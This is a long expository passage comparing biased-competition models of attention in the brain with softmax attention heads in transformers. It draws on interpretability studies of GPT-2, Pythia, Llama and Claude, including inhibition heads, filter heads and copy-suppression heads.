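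Reynolds and Heeger changed the sizes of the stimulus and the attention field in their model to reproduce conflicting results from two experiments on how attention interacts with contrast. This supports the model less than a successful prediction would, because they chose the sizes to make its output resemble the results and could only speculate about how widely the monkeys had spread their attention.

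Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, go further and assume that attention works only through normalization. Their model explains why attention has stronger effects when several stimuli share a receptive field, and it also fits separate measurements of attention and normalization in individual neurons. *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* fits a related model to 728 neurons. In that model, as in the 1999 model, attention multiplies both the excitation and the suppression that come from the attended location. *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression* applies the 2009 equations to human behaviour and brain imaging.

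Like the 1999 model, these equations do not specify the neural circuitry. Reynolds and Heeger call their model a mathematical abstraction and deliberately leave out the biophysics.

### Lateral inhibition in a circuit

In lateral inhibition, active neurons suppress their neighbours. Excitatory neurons cannot do this directly, since their own signals only excite, so they have to act through inhibitory cells. Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, define the simplest version. Two excitatory neurons with firing rates *x*₁ and *x*₂ receive outside inputs *u*₁ and *u*₂. Both excite a single inhibitory neuron, with rate *z*, which inhibits them both:

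d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + [*px*₁ − *qz* + *u*₁]

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + [*px*₂ − *qz* + *u*₂]

d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + [*r*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *sz*]

The square brackets keep the value inside them between 0 and 1. The four constants are connection strengths. Each excitatory neuron excites itself with strength *p*, receives inhibition with strength *q*, and excites the inhibitory neuron with strength *r*. The inhibitory neuron inhibits itself with strength *s*.

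If *p* is below 1, the circuit settles into the same final state from any starting point. If *r* is at least 1 + *s*, one fully active excitatory neuron can fully activate the inhibitory neuron. Betteti and colleagues show that when both conditions hold, the circuit produces a single winner if one input is at least 1 − *p* + *q* and the other is at most the negative of that value. This requirement is demanding, but suppression also occurs when the inputs are much closer together.

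For example, let *p* = 0.5, *q* = 1, *r* = 1.5 and *s* = 0.5, which satisfies both conditions. If only the first neuron gets an input, of 0.8, it settles at a rate of 0.53. If both get 0.8, each suppresses the other and settles at 0.32. If the first input then rises to 1.2, as a bias signal might cause, and the second stays at 0.8, the first neuron settles at 0.80 and the second at zero, because inhibition now cancels the second neuron's input completely. The first neuron fires at the same rate as it would if it alone received an input.

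This circuit also shows the time course that the fifth criterion requires. If all three neurons start at rest, the losing neuron's rate rises at first because the inhibitory neuron is not yet active, then falls back towards zero as inhibition builds up. The bias raises the first neuron's rate much more with a rival present (from 0.32 to 0.80) than without one (from 0.53 to 0.80).

Betteti and colleagues also stack these circuits, with each layer's output feeding the next. In one simulation, two inputs that differed by only 0.005 were almost indistinguishable in the first layer and fully separated by the fourth. Adding layers can therefore partly substitute for a longer competition. This is relevant to transformers, although each layer in the simulation still has its own feedback loop and settles before its output is used.

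### The same arithmetic in one attention head

In an attention head, the score *s*ᵢ for position *i* is the dot product of query and key, which transformers also divide by the square root of the key's length (the number of entries in it). With *v*ᵢ as the values, the weights *a*ᵢ and the output are:

*a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

output = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

Raising one score changes the weights at these rates:

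∂*a*ᵢ/∂*s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(1 − *a*ᵢ)

∂*a*ⱼ/∂*s*ᵢ = −*a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ for every other position *j*

The second expression is always negative, so raising one position's score lowers the weight of every other position, and these losses add up exactly to the weight that position gains. The expression is also symmetric, so raising *s*ⱼ lowers *a*ᵢ at the same rate as raising *s*ᵢ lowers *a*ⱼ.

Suppose an attention head can read from two positions, and a later component reads the content of the first as 1.0 and that of the second as 0.2. If their scores are equal, each has a weight of 0.5 and the output reads as 0.6. If the first score rises by 2, its weight becomes about 0.88 and the output about 0.90. If the second score rises by 2 instead, the output falls to about 0.30. If the head can read from only one position, that position has a weight of 1 whatever its score, so changing the score does not affect the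 output.

| Case | 1999 neuron model | One attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate alone | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Good candidate alone, with bias | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Poor candidate alone | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Both, no bias | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Both, bias towards the good one | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Both, bias towards the poor one | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The columns are similar because the formulas are nearly identical. Substitute exp(*s*ᵢ) for the total input *T* of each stimulus, and the fraction of that input that is excitatory for the value. The head then computes the same weighted average as the neuron model with *A* set to zero. Multiplying a stimulus's weights by five corresponds to adding about 1.6 to a score, because exp(1.6) is about 5. (The bias of 2 used for the head is slightly stronger than this.)

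The decay constant *A* works like an extra candidate that is always present and contributes nothing. Even a lone stimulus competes with it, which is why attention raises the neuron's response from 0.83 to 0.96. Ordinary softmax has no such constant, but trained transformers may acquire a rough substitute. They often place a large share of attention on the first few tokens regardless of meaning, a pattern known as an attention sink. If their values are small, those tokens would act much like *A*.

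The toy head meets the first three criteria by arithmetic alone:

- **Mutual suppression.** Each position's weight is 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when it has an equal rival.
- **A separate bias signal.** The query can change while the keys and values stay the same, and a different position then wins. Changing the query multiplies each exp(*s*ᵢ) by a factor that depends on how well the change matches that position's key, much as an attentional template favours objects that match it.
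- **A bias that matters mainly when there is a rival.** A change of score has no effect on a lone position and a large effect when two positions have similar scores.

Real prompts almost always have more than one token, so comparing a rival with neutral filler is more realistic. Suppose the filler's score is 3 below the candidate's. The candidate then starts with a weight of about 0.95, and raising its score by 2 adds only 0.04 to that weight. If the filler is replaced by a rival with the same score as the candidate, the same increase adds 0.38.

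These results hold for any softmax head, even one whose query and key matrices are random. Finding them in a head's attention weights is therefore no evidence that the model has learned to make candidates compete. The suppression does affect how much of each value the head copies, whereas in the softmax over output tokens it only changes how the result is reported. But showing that a trained model implements biased competition would require evidence from signals other than the attention weights.

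### Where the match fails

A losing position keeps its content, because layers only add to the residual stream. In the notation of Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, each layer updates the vector at a position as follows:

new vector = old vector + sum of all head outputs + feedforward output

In the toy example, the second position's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.12, but a head in the next layer can still read that position's content at full strength. But the losing neuron in the lateral-inhibition circuit has stopped firing, so a later area that depends on it gets no signal.

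The formula also sums the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and different heads can favor different values. Suppose a second head has the same two values available but a query that raises the second score by 2. One head outputs 0.90 and the other 0.30. If they write to the same direction in the residual stream, the total is 1.2, the same as for two heads with no bias, so the layer as a whole favors neither value even though each head clearly selects one.

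Softmax weights are also never negative, which confines a head's output to the range spanned by its values, as Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*. In the toy example, the output always stays between 0.2 and 1.0. Similarly, the average V4 neuron's response to a pair of stimuli falls between its responses to each one alone. But the suppression happens differently, because an inhibitory neuron subtracts from another neuron's activity and can silence it, while the weight on a position can only shrink towards zero.

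A head can still subtract content from the residual stream if its values point the opposite way. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with every softmax weight multiplied by −1. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 3.1915, against 3.1911 for the ordinary model. Training can compensate by reversing the values, so the sign of the weights indicates little about whether a head promotes or suppresses the content it attends to. But all the weights in an ordinary head share one sign, so the head cannot add one position's content and subtract another's through the weights alone.

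Finally, an attention head computes its weights once, with no feedback loop. Each score depends only on the query and one key, so a high score at another position lowers a position's weight without changing its score. In the lateral-inhibition circuit, by contrast, suppressing the loser reduces the drive to the inhibitory neuron, which changes the inhibition on the winner, and so on until the firing rates stop changing.

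Softmax and the lateral-inhibition circuit also differ in how a third candidate affects the other two. In softmax, a third position lowers both of the other weights by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at exp(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ). In the circuit, a third active neuron increases the inhibition on the other two by an equal amount, which may silence the weaker one and leave the stronger one firing.

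The neural formulas share some of these failures. The input groups in the 1999 model keep their activity when they lose the competition, and the 2009 equation gives only the final response. So the attention head matches these formulas better than visual cortex, where neurons that code a distractor respond at first and then fall quiet.

### Arguments for a shared organisation

Gao and colleagues make the most direct claim of equivalence. They compare softmax with the standard formula for divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's transformed input by a constant plus the sum of all the neurons' transformed inputs. If the transformation is an exponential and the constant is zero, the formula becomes softmax. They conclude that softmax attention is essentially a special case of neural competition, with the denominator acting as lateral inhibition.

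The algebra is right, but it doesn't support the second half of the conclusion. Division by a sum describes a result that inhibitory cells can produce, but so can a chip that adds up exponentials and divides. Gao and colleagues also argue that normalization produces lateral inhibition during training, because adjusting the winning score affects the gradients of the losing ones. That coupling is real, but it shapes what the network learns and is not an interaction between signals while the trained network processes a prompt.

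They also tested how much normalization matters by training the same small GPT-2 model with and without each part of softmax.

| Exponential | Normalization | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.4138 |
| Yes | No | 3.2470 |
| No | Yes | 3.3297 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.1911 |

Gao and colleagues attribute the benefit of normalization to competition between tokens, but their results suggest a more modest role. Removing normalization raised the loss by 0.056, while removing the exponential raised it by 0.139. Normalization also keeps the size of a head's output stable, which could help training even if competition were unimportant, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

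*A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) argues from biology. It cites evidence of divisive normalization in several brain systems, including motion processing, reward coding and the fly's sense of smell. It also cites a remark by Heeger that normalization can approximate softmax, which would mean that a circuit already found in many places could perform softmax-like selection. However, the paper notes that the biological formula raises inputs to a power, whereas softmax uses an exponential.

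Multiplying all inputs by the same factor above 1 sharpens the competition in softmax but leaves it unchanged in the neural model if that model has no constant. For example, softmax gives inputs of 2 and 1 shares of 0.73 and 0.27, which become 0.88 and 0.12 when both inputs double. The neural model, with a power of 2 and no constant, gives shares of 0.80 and 0.20 in both cases. The difference disappears if the softmax score is proportional to the logarithm of the neural input, a relation that Gao and colleagues derive for a modified form of attention. Their derivation doesn't settle whether anything in cortex corresponds to such a score.

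*Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), a textbook-style introduction, presents normalization and attention as canonical computations, meaning operations that recur across many brain areas. It states that the normalization step in an attention head effectively forces the network to focus on a few keys. This claim is too strong, because normalization only makes positions share a fixed total, and the head focuses only when the differences in score are large. If one key scores 2 above all the others, which are tied, it gets 88% of the weight when there are two keys, 45% when there are ten, and less than 1% when there are a thousand. This also complicates the idea of a shared limited resource, because many low-scoring keys can together take most of the weight without any one of them taking much.

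Johnson and Huo use "competition for attention" in a different sense, to mean a contest between good and bad outputs, such as "round" and "flat" in answer to a question about the Earth's shape. In their simplified model, a head mixes the content of the conversation into one vector, and the model selects the output that has the larger dot product with this vector. For six small language models, their formula correctly predicted whether the shift to a bad output would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, leaving out two that were close to the boundary. The two outputs compete for selection, but neither suppresses the other, because each output's dot product is the same whether or not the other exists.

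*Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (Garavaglia and Giunti, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for an attention head made of neurons. Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and a column here is a local circuit of these cells and nearby inhibitory ones. Garavaglia and Giunti propose that groups of columns in the language regions of the posterior temporal lobe could perform the functions of an attention head, without necessarily using the same mathematics.

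They start from the idea that signals in an attention head play two roles. Some pass through a connection, and others set the strength of a connection for the current input. In their circuit, one group of pyramidal neurons carries the query signals to a second stage. Inhibitory neurons carry the key signals and contact the endings of the query neurons' axons, where they can regulate transmitter release. Another group of pyramidal neurons carries the value signals and adjusts the connections from the second stage to a third by promoting the growth of dendritic spines, small outgrowths on the receiving neuron where new synapses can form.

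Each mechanism has some experimental support on its own. Inhibitory contacts onto axon endings are well documented, and local stimulation with glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, can make new spines grow in developing cortical neurons. But Garavaglia and Giunti say it is an open question whether the full arrangement exists in these regions, and whether spines could form and start working fast enough for language processing. Speed seems an especially serious problem, because an attention head needs new weights for every token.

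The softmax is the bigger gap for biased competition. Garavaglia and Giunti include a block for it in their diagram but leave its circuit to future work. Softmax is the only step in a head at which one position's score affects another's weight. Without it, the circuit would transmit each signal according to how well its key matched the query, and adding a rival would not weaken the other signals. Evidence for the rest of the circuit would therefore support input-dependent connections in cortex, but not competition. Divisive normalization is an obvious candidate for the missing step.

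The proposal makes one anatomical prediction. If attention heads correspond to temporal regions and the rest of each layer to frontal regions, more fibres should run from temporal to frontal cortex than in the other direction, because the last layer has no connection back to an attention head. In a standard 12-layer model, the ratio would be only 12 to 11. Such a small difference would be hard to measure, and finding it would provide little evidence about what the columns compute.

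### Objections to the parallel

Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, accept that softmax gives some inputs more weight at the expense of others, and that this resembles selective attention. They raise three objections to taking the parallel further.

One objection to the comparison is that human attention copes with limited capacity, while a transformer can process its whole input in parallel given enough computing power. This is true of the architecture as a whole. But biased competition also assumes that objects are processed in parallel, with the limit arising where they share neurons. A single attention head has a comparable constraint, and the small workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude suggests that trained models can have others. The objection is stronger against the claim that softmax exists because capacity is scarce.

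Another difference is that brains have separate top-down and bottom-up pathways, while a transformer processes information in one direction with weights learned from data. A transformer can still use task signals without a top-down pathway within a single pass. An instruction earlier in the prompt can change the residual stream at the current position, and therefore the query, without changing the learned weights. This meets the second criterion, which requires a separate influence but not a particular route for it.

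Biased competition explains selection through interactions between neurons, whether or not the person consciously chose the favoured stimulus. The remaining objection therefore has little bearing on it. That objection is that people direct their attention according to goals and intentions, whereas attention in a transformer is a mathematical construct. This difference may still matter a great deal for comparing people with language models.

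Models built to resemble the brain more closely include some mechanisms that an ordinary attention head lacks. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) combines self-attention with a recurrent network that keeps an internal state and feeds it back into the next round of attention. The paper concludes that top-down influences and recurrent feedback make primate-like attention possible in a transformer. This supports the objection about pathways, although a mechanism can be sufficient without being necessary.

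In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues start from the processes they consider important for attention in the brain: feedforward, top-down and lateral processing, recurrence, and divisive normalization. Their network processes an image several times. On the first pass, its attention maps are flat and carry no information about the task. On each later pass, it multiplies its visual features by maps from the previous pass, which combine information about the image and the task.

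The network learned to find and name a digit at a cued location with 99% accuracy. It also reproduced some human limitations, including a form of inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while attending to something else. Its maps change the features themselves, so the network's representation of an ignored object can weaken from one pass to the next.

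## Heads that steer selection away from a candidate

Every softmax head gives some positions more weight at the expense of others, whatever the model has learned. To find a bias signal in a trained model, researchers have to work out what determines the attention scores. They have done this most thoroughly for GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, using sentences of one type, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification.

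Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. They found a circuit of 26 heads that produces most of this difference.

### How the circuit selects Mary

The main steps run in order from the early layers to the late ones:

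1. At the second "John", two kinds of head detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, which an earlier head has marked as following "John". Both kinds write information about the position of the first "John" into the residual stream.
2. At the final word, "to", four inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position. (Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition Heads, with S for "subject".)
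3. Mover heads, also at the final word, attend to the names in the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to. The output of the inhibition heads makes them attend less to "John", so they copy "Mary".

The inhibition heads act through the mover heads' queries. Let *x* be the residual stream at the final position without the inhibition heads' output, and let *h* be that output. A mover head multiplies the sum of the two by a fixed matrix *W* to get its query. Leaving out normalization and scaling, its score for position *i* is

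*s*ᵢ = (*Wx*)·*k*ᵢ + (*Wh*)·*k*ᵢ

where *k*ᵢ is the key at that position. The second term is the bias, and it is lower for "John" than for "Mary". The keys and values of the two names stay as they were.

### What patching and ablation showed

Wang and colleagues found these heads with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then reran the original, replacing one head's output with its output from the other version along only one route, such as the route into the mover heads' queries. If the preference for "Mary" shrank, that route carried useful information.

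Patching the route from all four inhibition heads to the mover heads' queries made the mover heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The inhibition heads therefore cause the mover heads to attend to "Mary" over the first "John".

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues separated the information in the inhibition heads' output about which name to avoid from the information about which position to avoid. They took the heads' output from altered sentences and inserted it while the model processed the original sentence. The table gives the average logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name.

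| Name to avoid | Correct position to avoid | Position of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing both kinds of information made the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", although the sentence was the same. This is very close to the test the second criterion requires, in which an experimenter changes a separate signal and a different candidate wins.

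The effects of the two signals are roughly additive. If *P* is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and *T* is 1, 0 or −1 for the correct, unrelated or reversed name, the difference is about 2.31*P* + 0.99*T*. So position matters more than twice as much as the name. Relative position seems to be what matters, since adding a longer opening to the altered sentences left the difference almost unchanged.

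Ablating all three main mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Ablation alone could therefore have made the mover heads look unimportant. The circuit's 26 heads on their own reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found large gaps in their account when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose them. They also left the feedforward blocks mostly unexplained. The circuit includes two "negative name mover heads", which lower the logits of the names they attend to, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate about their purpose.

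### One direction, two names

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how the inhibition signal travels between layers. A head in GPT-2 small can be split mathematically into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another. In most inhibition heads, one or two of these components matched the mover head's query-key matrix far better than the rest. Merullo and colleagues call such a match a low-rank communication channel, in which an earlier head writes along a few directions and a later head reads from them.

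The test of the channels used an inhibition score, defined as the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". The score ranges from 1, when all the attention goes to "Mary", to −1, when it all goes to the first "John". Deleting the best-matched component from a single inhibition head generally lowered the score by 7–14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. That is a substantial drop, since each deletion removed only one component out of 64 and left the other three heads intact.

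They then replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along one of these directions and varied its length and sign. A vector pointing one way made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and one pointing the other way made it avoid the second. The inserted vector came from the head's weights and carried no information about Mary, John or who had given the drink, so the direction indicates a name's position in the sequence of names.

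Experiments of this kind can mislead, because forcing a value along a direction may produce an effect through a pathway the model does not normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the values along the inhibition channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences. The model's preference for the original answer fell by 97.5% on average, but the answer flipped in only 35% of cases. These results suggest that the channel is a major route for the signal, though probably not the only one.

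*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that this signal simply inhibits a name. Their method removes the contributions of earlier components from a head's input, most influential first, until the head stops attending to a given position. In GPT-2 small, they found the same mover head gets very different signals depending on which name comes first.

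In a sentence that begins "When John and Mary went to the store", several heads mark "Mary" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". One of the known inhibition heads writes the same feature at the final word, and the mover head attends to "Mary" because the two features match. "John" is still suppressed, but the signal identifies the name to select, much as an attentional template would. When "Mary" comes first, as in the original example, the mover head uses vaguer cues about sentence structure.

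Both descriptions can be right because softmax depends only on differences between scores. If a head divides its attention between two positions, raising Mary's score by 2 has the same effect as lowering John's by 2. The label "inhibition head" therefore describes a result, and the underlying signal may favour one candidate, disfavour the other, or do both. But a language model wrote the feature descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive.

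### Crowding

When there are only two names, a single direction can point to either. Merullo and colleagues made the task harder with what they call a laundry list. The prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must supply the missing one. Accuracy falls as the list grows, even though the model can attend to every item.

When Merullo and colleagues varied a single component of the inhibition signal, the mover head switched between the first and last objects and mostly skipped those in between. By varying three components together, from two of the heads, they could make it attend to the others as well. They tried thousands of points in this three-dimensional space and recorded which object the mover head attended to for each one. The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. The regions shrank as objects were added and began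 to break up at around nine or ten objects.

This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the shared resource in biased competition. Each added object leaves less of the resource for the others, as in a receptive field.

But lack of room explains only part of the model's difficulty. In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues set the three components to values from a region that suited the position of the correct answer. Accuracy on lists of three rose from 64% to 86%, and on lists of eight it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. Even on short lists, then, the model was evidently producing a worse signal than the space allowed. The smaller gains on long lists fit a capacity limit better. The choice of three dimensions also affects the result. Merullo and colleagues left out one inhibition head, partly to make the space easier to draw, so the real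 channel may have more room.

Larger models have interference problems too. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) examines tasks in which a model has to judge whether a letter matches the one a fixed number of steps back. When the content of the distracting letters was removed, models did better at three steps back than they had at two steps with that content intact. Across a 200-fold range of model sizes, larger models depended less on the heads identified for the task but gained more from removing the distractors' content. This limit may differ from the one in the laundry-list task, because here the content of the distractors interferes with the answer, whereas in the laundry-list task the model struggles to point to the right item.

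### The same heads without the right input

In *Talking Heads*, the inhibition heads are useful because repetition identifies the items to avoid. In an earlier paper, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested a task without that cue. They first found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, then gave that model the new task, called Colored Objects. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

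GPT-2 medium's output was always one of the three colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as in the Mary and John task. The main difference was that "content gatherer" heads had replaced the inhibition heads. Content gatherer heads copy information about the question, such as the word "pencil", to the final position, where it helps the mover heads select the matching colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance for three colours.

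The inhibition heads were also active, but they attended to all three colours and to the answer in the solved example, and did not tend to single out the wrong colours. Their output was slightly harmful, since replacing it with activations from another prompt improved the logit difference by about 1–3%.

Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the original circuit. When they also forced a negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy reached 93.7%, with no new mistakes. These results show that the later heads can use an inhibition signal in a task with no repeated names. Because the experimenters supplied the information about which answers were wrong, the results don't show that GPT-2 medium could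 have solved the task unaided.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns reaches the inhibition heads too late. The content gatherer heads are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have finished identifying the object when the inhibition heads run. A network with feedback could run them again once the object was identified, but GPT-2 medium cannot do so in a single forward pass.

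### How close this comes to biased competition

The inhibition heads are the closest parallel to a bias signal among the transformer components known to suppress a candidate. Their output is separate from the representations of the names, it enters the comparison used to choose between the names, and changing it can reverse the outcome.

The source of the signal is less like the brain's top-down bias. A person looking for a red pen holds a goal in mind, but the inhibition heads respond to repetition in the text. Wang and colleagues showed this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names appeared twice. The grammar still made Mary the one to receive the drink, but the model now ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The added sentences were similar in length,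 so length alone can't explain the errors. A preference for the name that has not been repeated resembles what Desimone and Duncan describe as the bottom-up advantage of a new object over a familiar one.

The circuit also lacks mutual suppression. "John" loses attention because it occurs twice, and nothing in the circuit increases this penalty when the evidence for "Mary" gets stronger. When both names are repeated, the inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", but this is a response to the repetition of "Mary" and doesn't require a competing name. The circuit also doesn't weaken the representation of "John", because the inhibition signal changes the query at the final position and leaves the vectors at both occurrences of "John" unchanged.

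It is harder to tell whether the bias matters mainly when there is a rival. A large change in a mover head's attention weights would be weak evidence, because the weights of any softmax head change a lot in response to a bias when two positions have similar scores. A better test would compare how the same inhibition signal affects the internal signal for "John" when the prompt contains "Mary" and when neutral filler replaces "Mary".

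### Features that set attention scores in larger models

Heads that steer attention away from a repeated name also occur in models other than GPT-2. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identifies them in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, where they develop later in training than heads that copy the name. In larger models, researchers have begun to break attention scores down into features, which are directions in the residual stream that each correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

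Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, broke down attention scores in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it can be written as a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the query's position and one at the key's, plus some error terms. Positive contributions raise the score and negative ones lower it.

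In one example, the model must pick the year World War II ended from three options. A "correct answer" feature is active at 1945, and certain heads tend to attend to any position with this feature. This tendency is stronger when features at the final position indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues changed the model's choice by weakening the "correct answer" feature at the right answer and strengthening it at a wrong one. This experiment altered the evidence for the candidates, so it is closer to brightening one of two bars than to telling a monkey which bar to attend to. The multiple-choice features at the final position are a better match for a bias signal.

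A second example comes from prompts about whether a banana is yellow or red. Kamath and colleagues describe concordance heads, which attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads, which attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. The combination of "banana" and "yellow" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while "banana" and "red" has the opposite effects. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries, they could flip the model's answer from yes to no. Each head's own weights determine whether a combination raises or lowers its score, so a concordance head does not become less active because a discordance head has become more active. In this respect the two groups differ from populations of neurons that inhibit each other, although they look similar.

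Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in the same model that suppresses a whole class of candidates. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was in another. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. In the residual stream, the directions for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, while the similarity for cities in other countries stays near zero. The head therefore picks out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the cities that are in the country.

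That is a clear case of a query acting against particular candidates, and it doesn't depend on repetition. But on ordinary text, many of the head's attention patterns did not obviously fit the rule, so same-set suppression is probably only part of what the head does. Feature-by-feature rules are also hard to write for smaller models. For GPT-2 small, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that attention can depend on a balance of positive and negative interactions, which its simple rules do not yet capture. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead divides a head's scores into contributions from pairs of weight components.

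The best match for an attentional template comes from heads that select items instead of avoiding them. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads that pick out the items in a list that meet a requested condition, such as being a fruit. The query contains a compact representation of the condition. When the researchers extracted this representation and applied it to a different list, even in another format or language, the model selected items by the same condition. This signal comes from a stated task and favours the items that match it, as a template does. In some situations, though, the model instead checks each item as it reads it and stores the result with that item, which leaves less for a later bias signal to do.

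In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) located the relevant features in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. They compared queries and keys in cases where a feature matched with cases where it didn't, and kept the directions that accounted for the difference. In Llama, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the parts of the keys along these directions between two items moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other.

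Lee and colleagues also studied prompts that place objects in lettered boxes and ask which box holds a given object. The heads used both the order of the objects, which needed two or three directions, and their identity, which usually needed nine or ten. Changing either moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. So several signals can bias the same selection at once, as biased competition also allows. The small number of directions for order resembles the crowded space in GPT-2 small, but that number did not seem to depend on how many objects Lee and colleagues used to find it.

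These methods explain scores much better than they explain competition. Kamath and colleagues point out that understanding why a head attends to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to the others, and that they still have to search for important inhibitory effects by hand. Luger and colleagues add that they examine one query and one key at a time, so they would miss any logic that depends on competition between keys. For example, a head could attend to one item when it is present and to another only when the first is absent, simply by giving the first a higher score. The first item would then lower the second one's weight but not its score. To lower the score too, earlier layers would have to change the query or the second item's key in response to the first item.

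## Heads that lower the leading candidate

On the Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 small's two negative name mover heads lower the logit of "Mary", the right answer, after the name mover heads have copied it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) repeats the hypothesis that this guards against overconfident errors.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text and found a more general pattern that also accounts for the head's behaviour with names. The head is L10H7, meaning head 7 of layer 10. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so it is in the eleventh of the model's 12 layers.

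### How copy suppression works

The next word after "All's fair in love and" should be "war", but the layers before L10H7 favour "love", copying a word from earlier in the sentence. At the position of "and", the residual stream has a large component along the direction that raises the logit of "love". L10H7 computes its query from the residual stream, and the query matches the key at "love". The head attends to that position and adds a vector in the opposite direction, which lowers the logit of "love".

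Suppose "love" has a logit of 5, "war" has 4, and no other word is plausible. "Love" leads with a probability of 73%. If the head subtracts 1.5 from the logit for "love", "war" leads with 62%. As in the earlier Paris and Rome example, "war" gains probability even though its own logit hasn't increased.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a copy suppression head lowers a token's logit only if the token appears in the context and the model is already confident that it comes next. The suppression also affects close variants of the word. In a text about private prisons, for example, the head attended to "prisons" and lowered the logit of "prison".

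### What each figure measures

McDougall and colleagues first used L10H7's weights to calculate what the head would output if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary of about 50,000, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave more than 10% of its attention to a position, the token there was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

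A second calculation tested where the head attends. It compared a query built from the direction that predicts one token with the keys of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, so a head that only matched similar vectors might also pass this test. But the match was much weaker when the query represented a token that was present rather than one the model was predicting.

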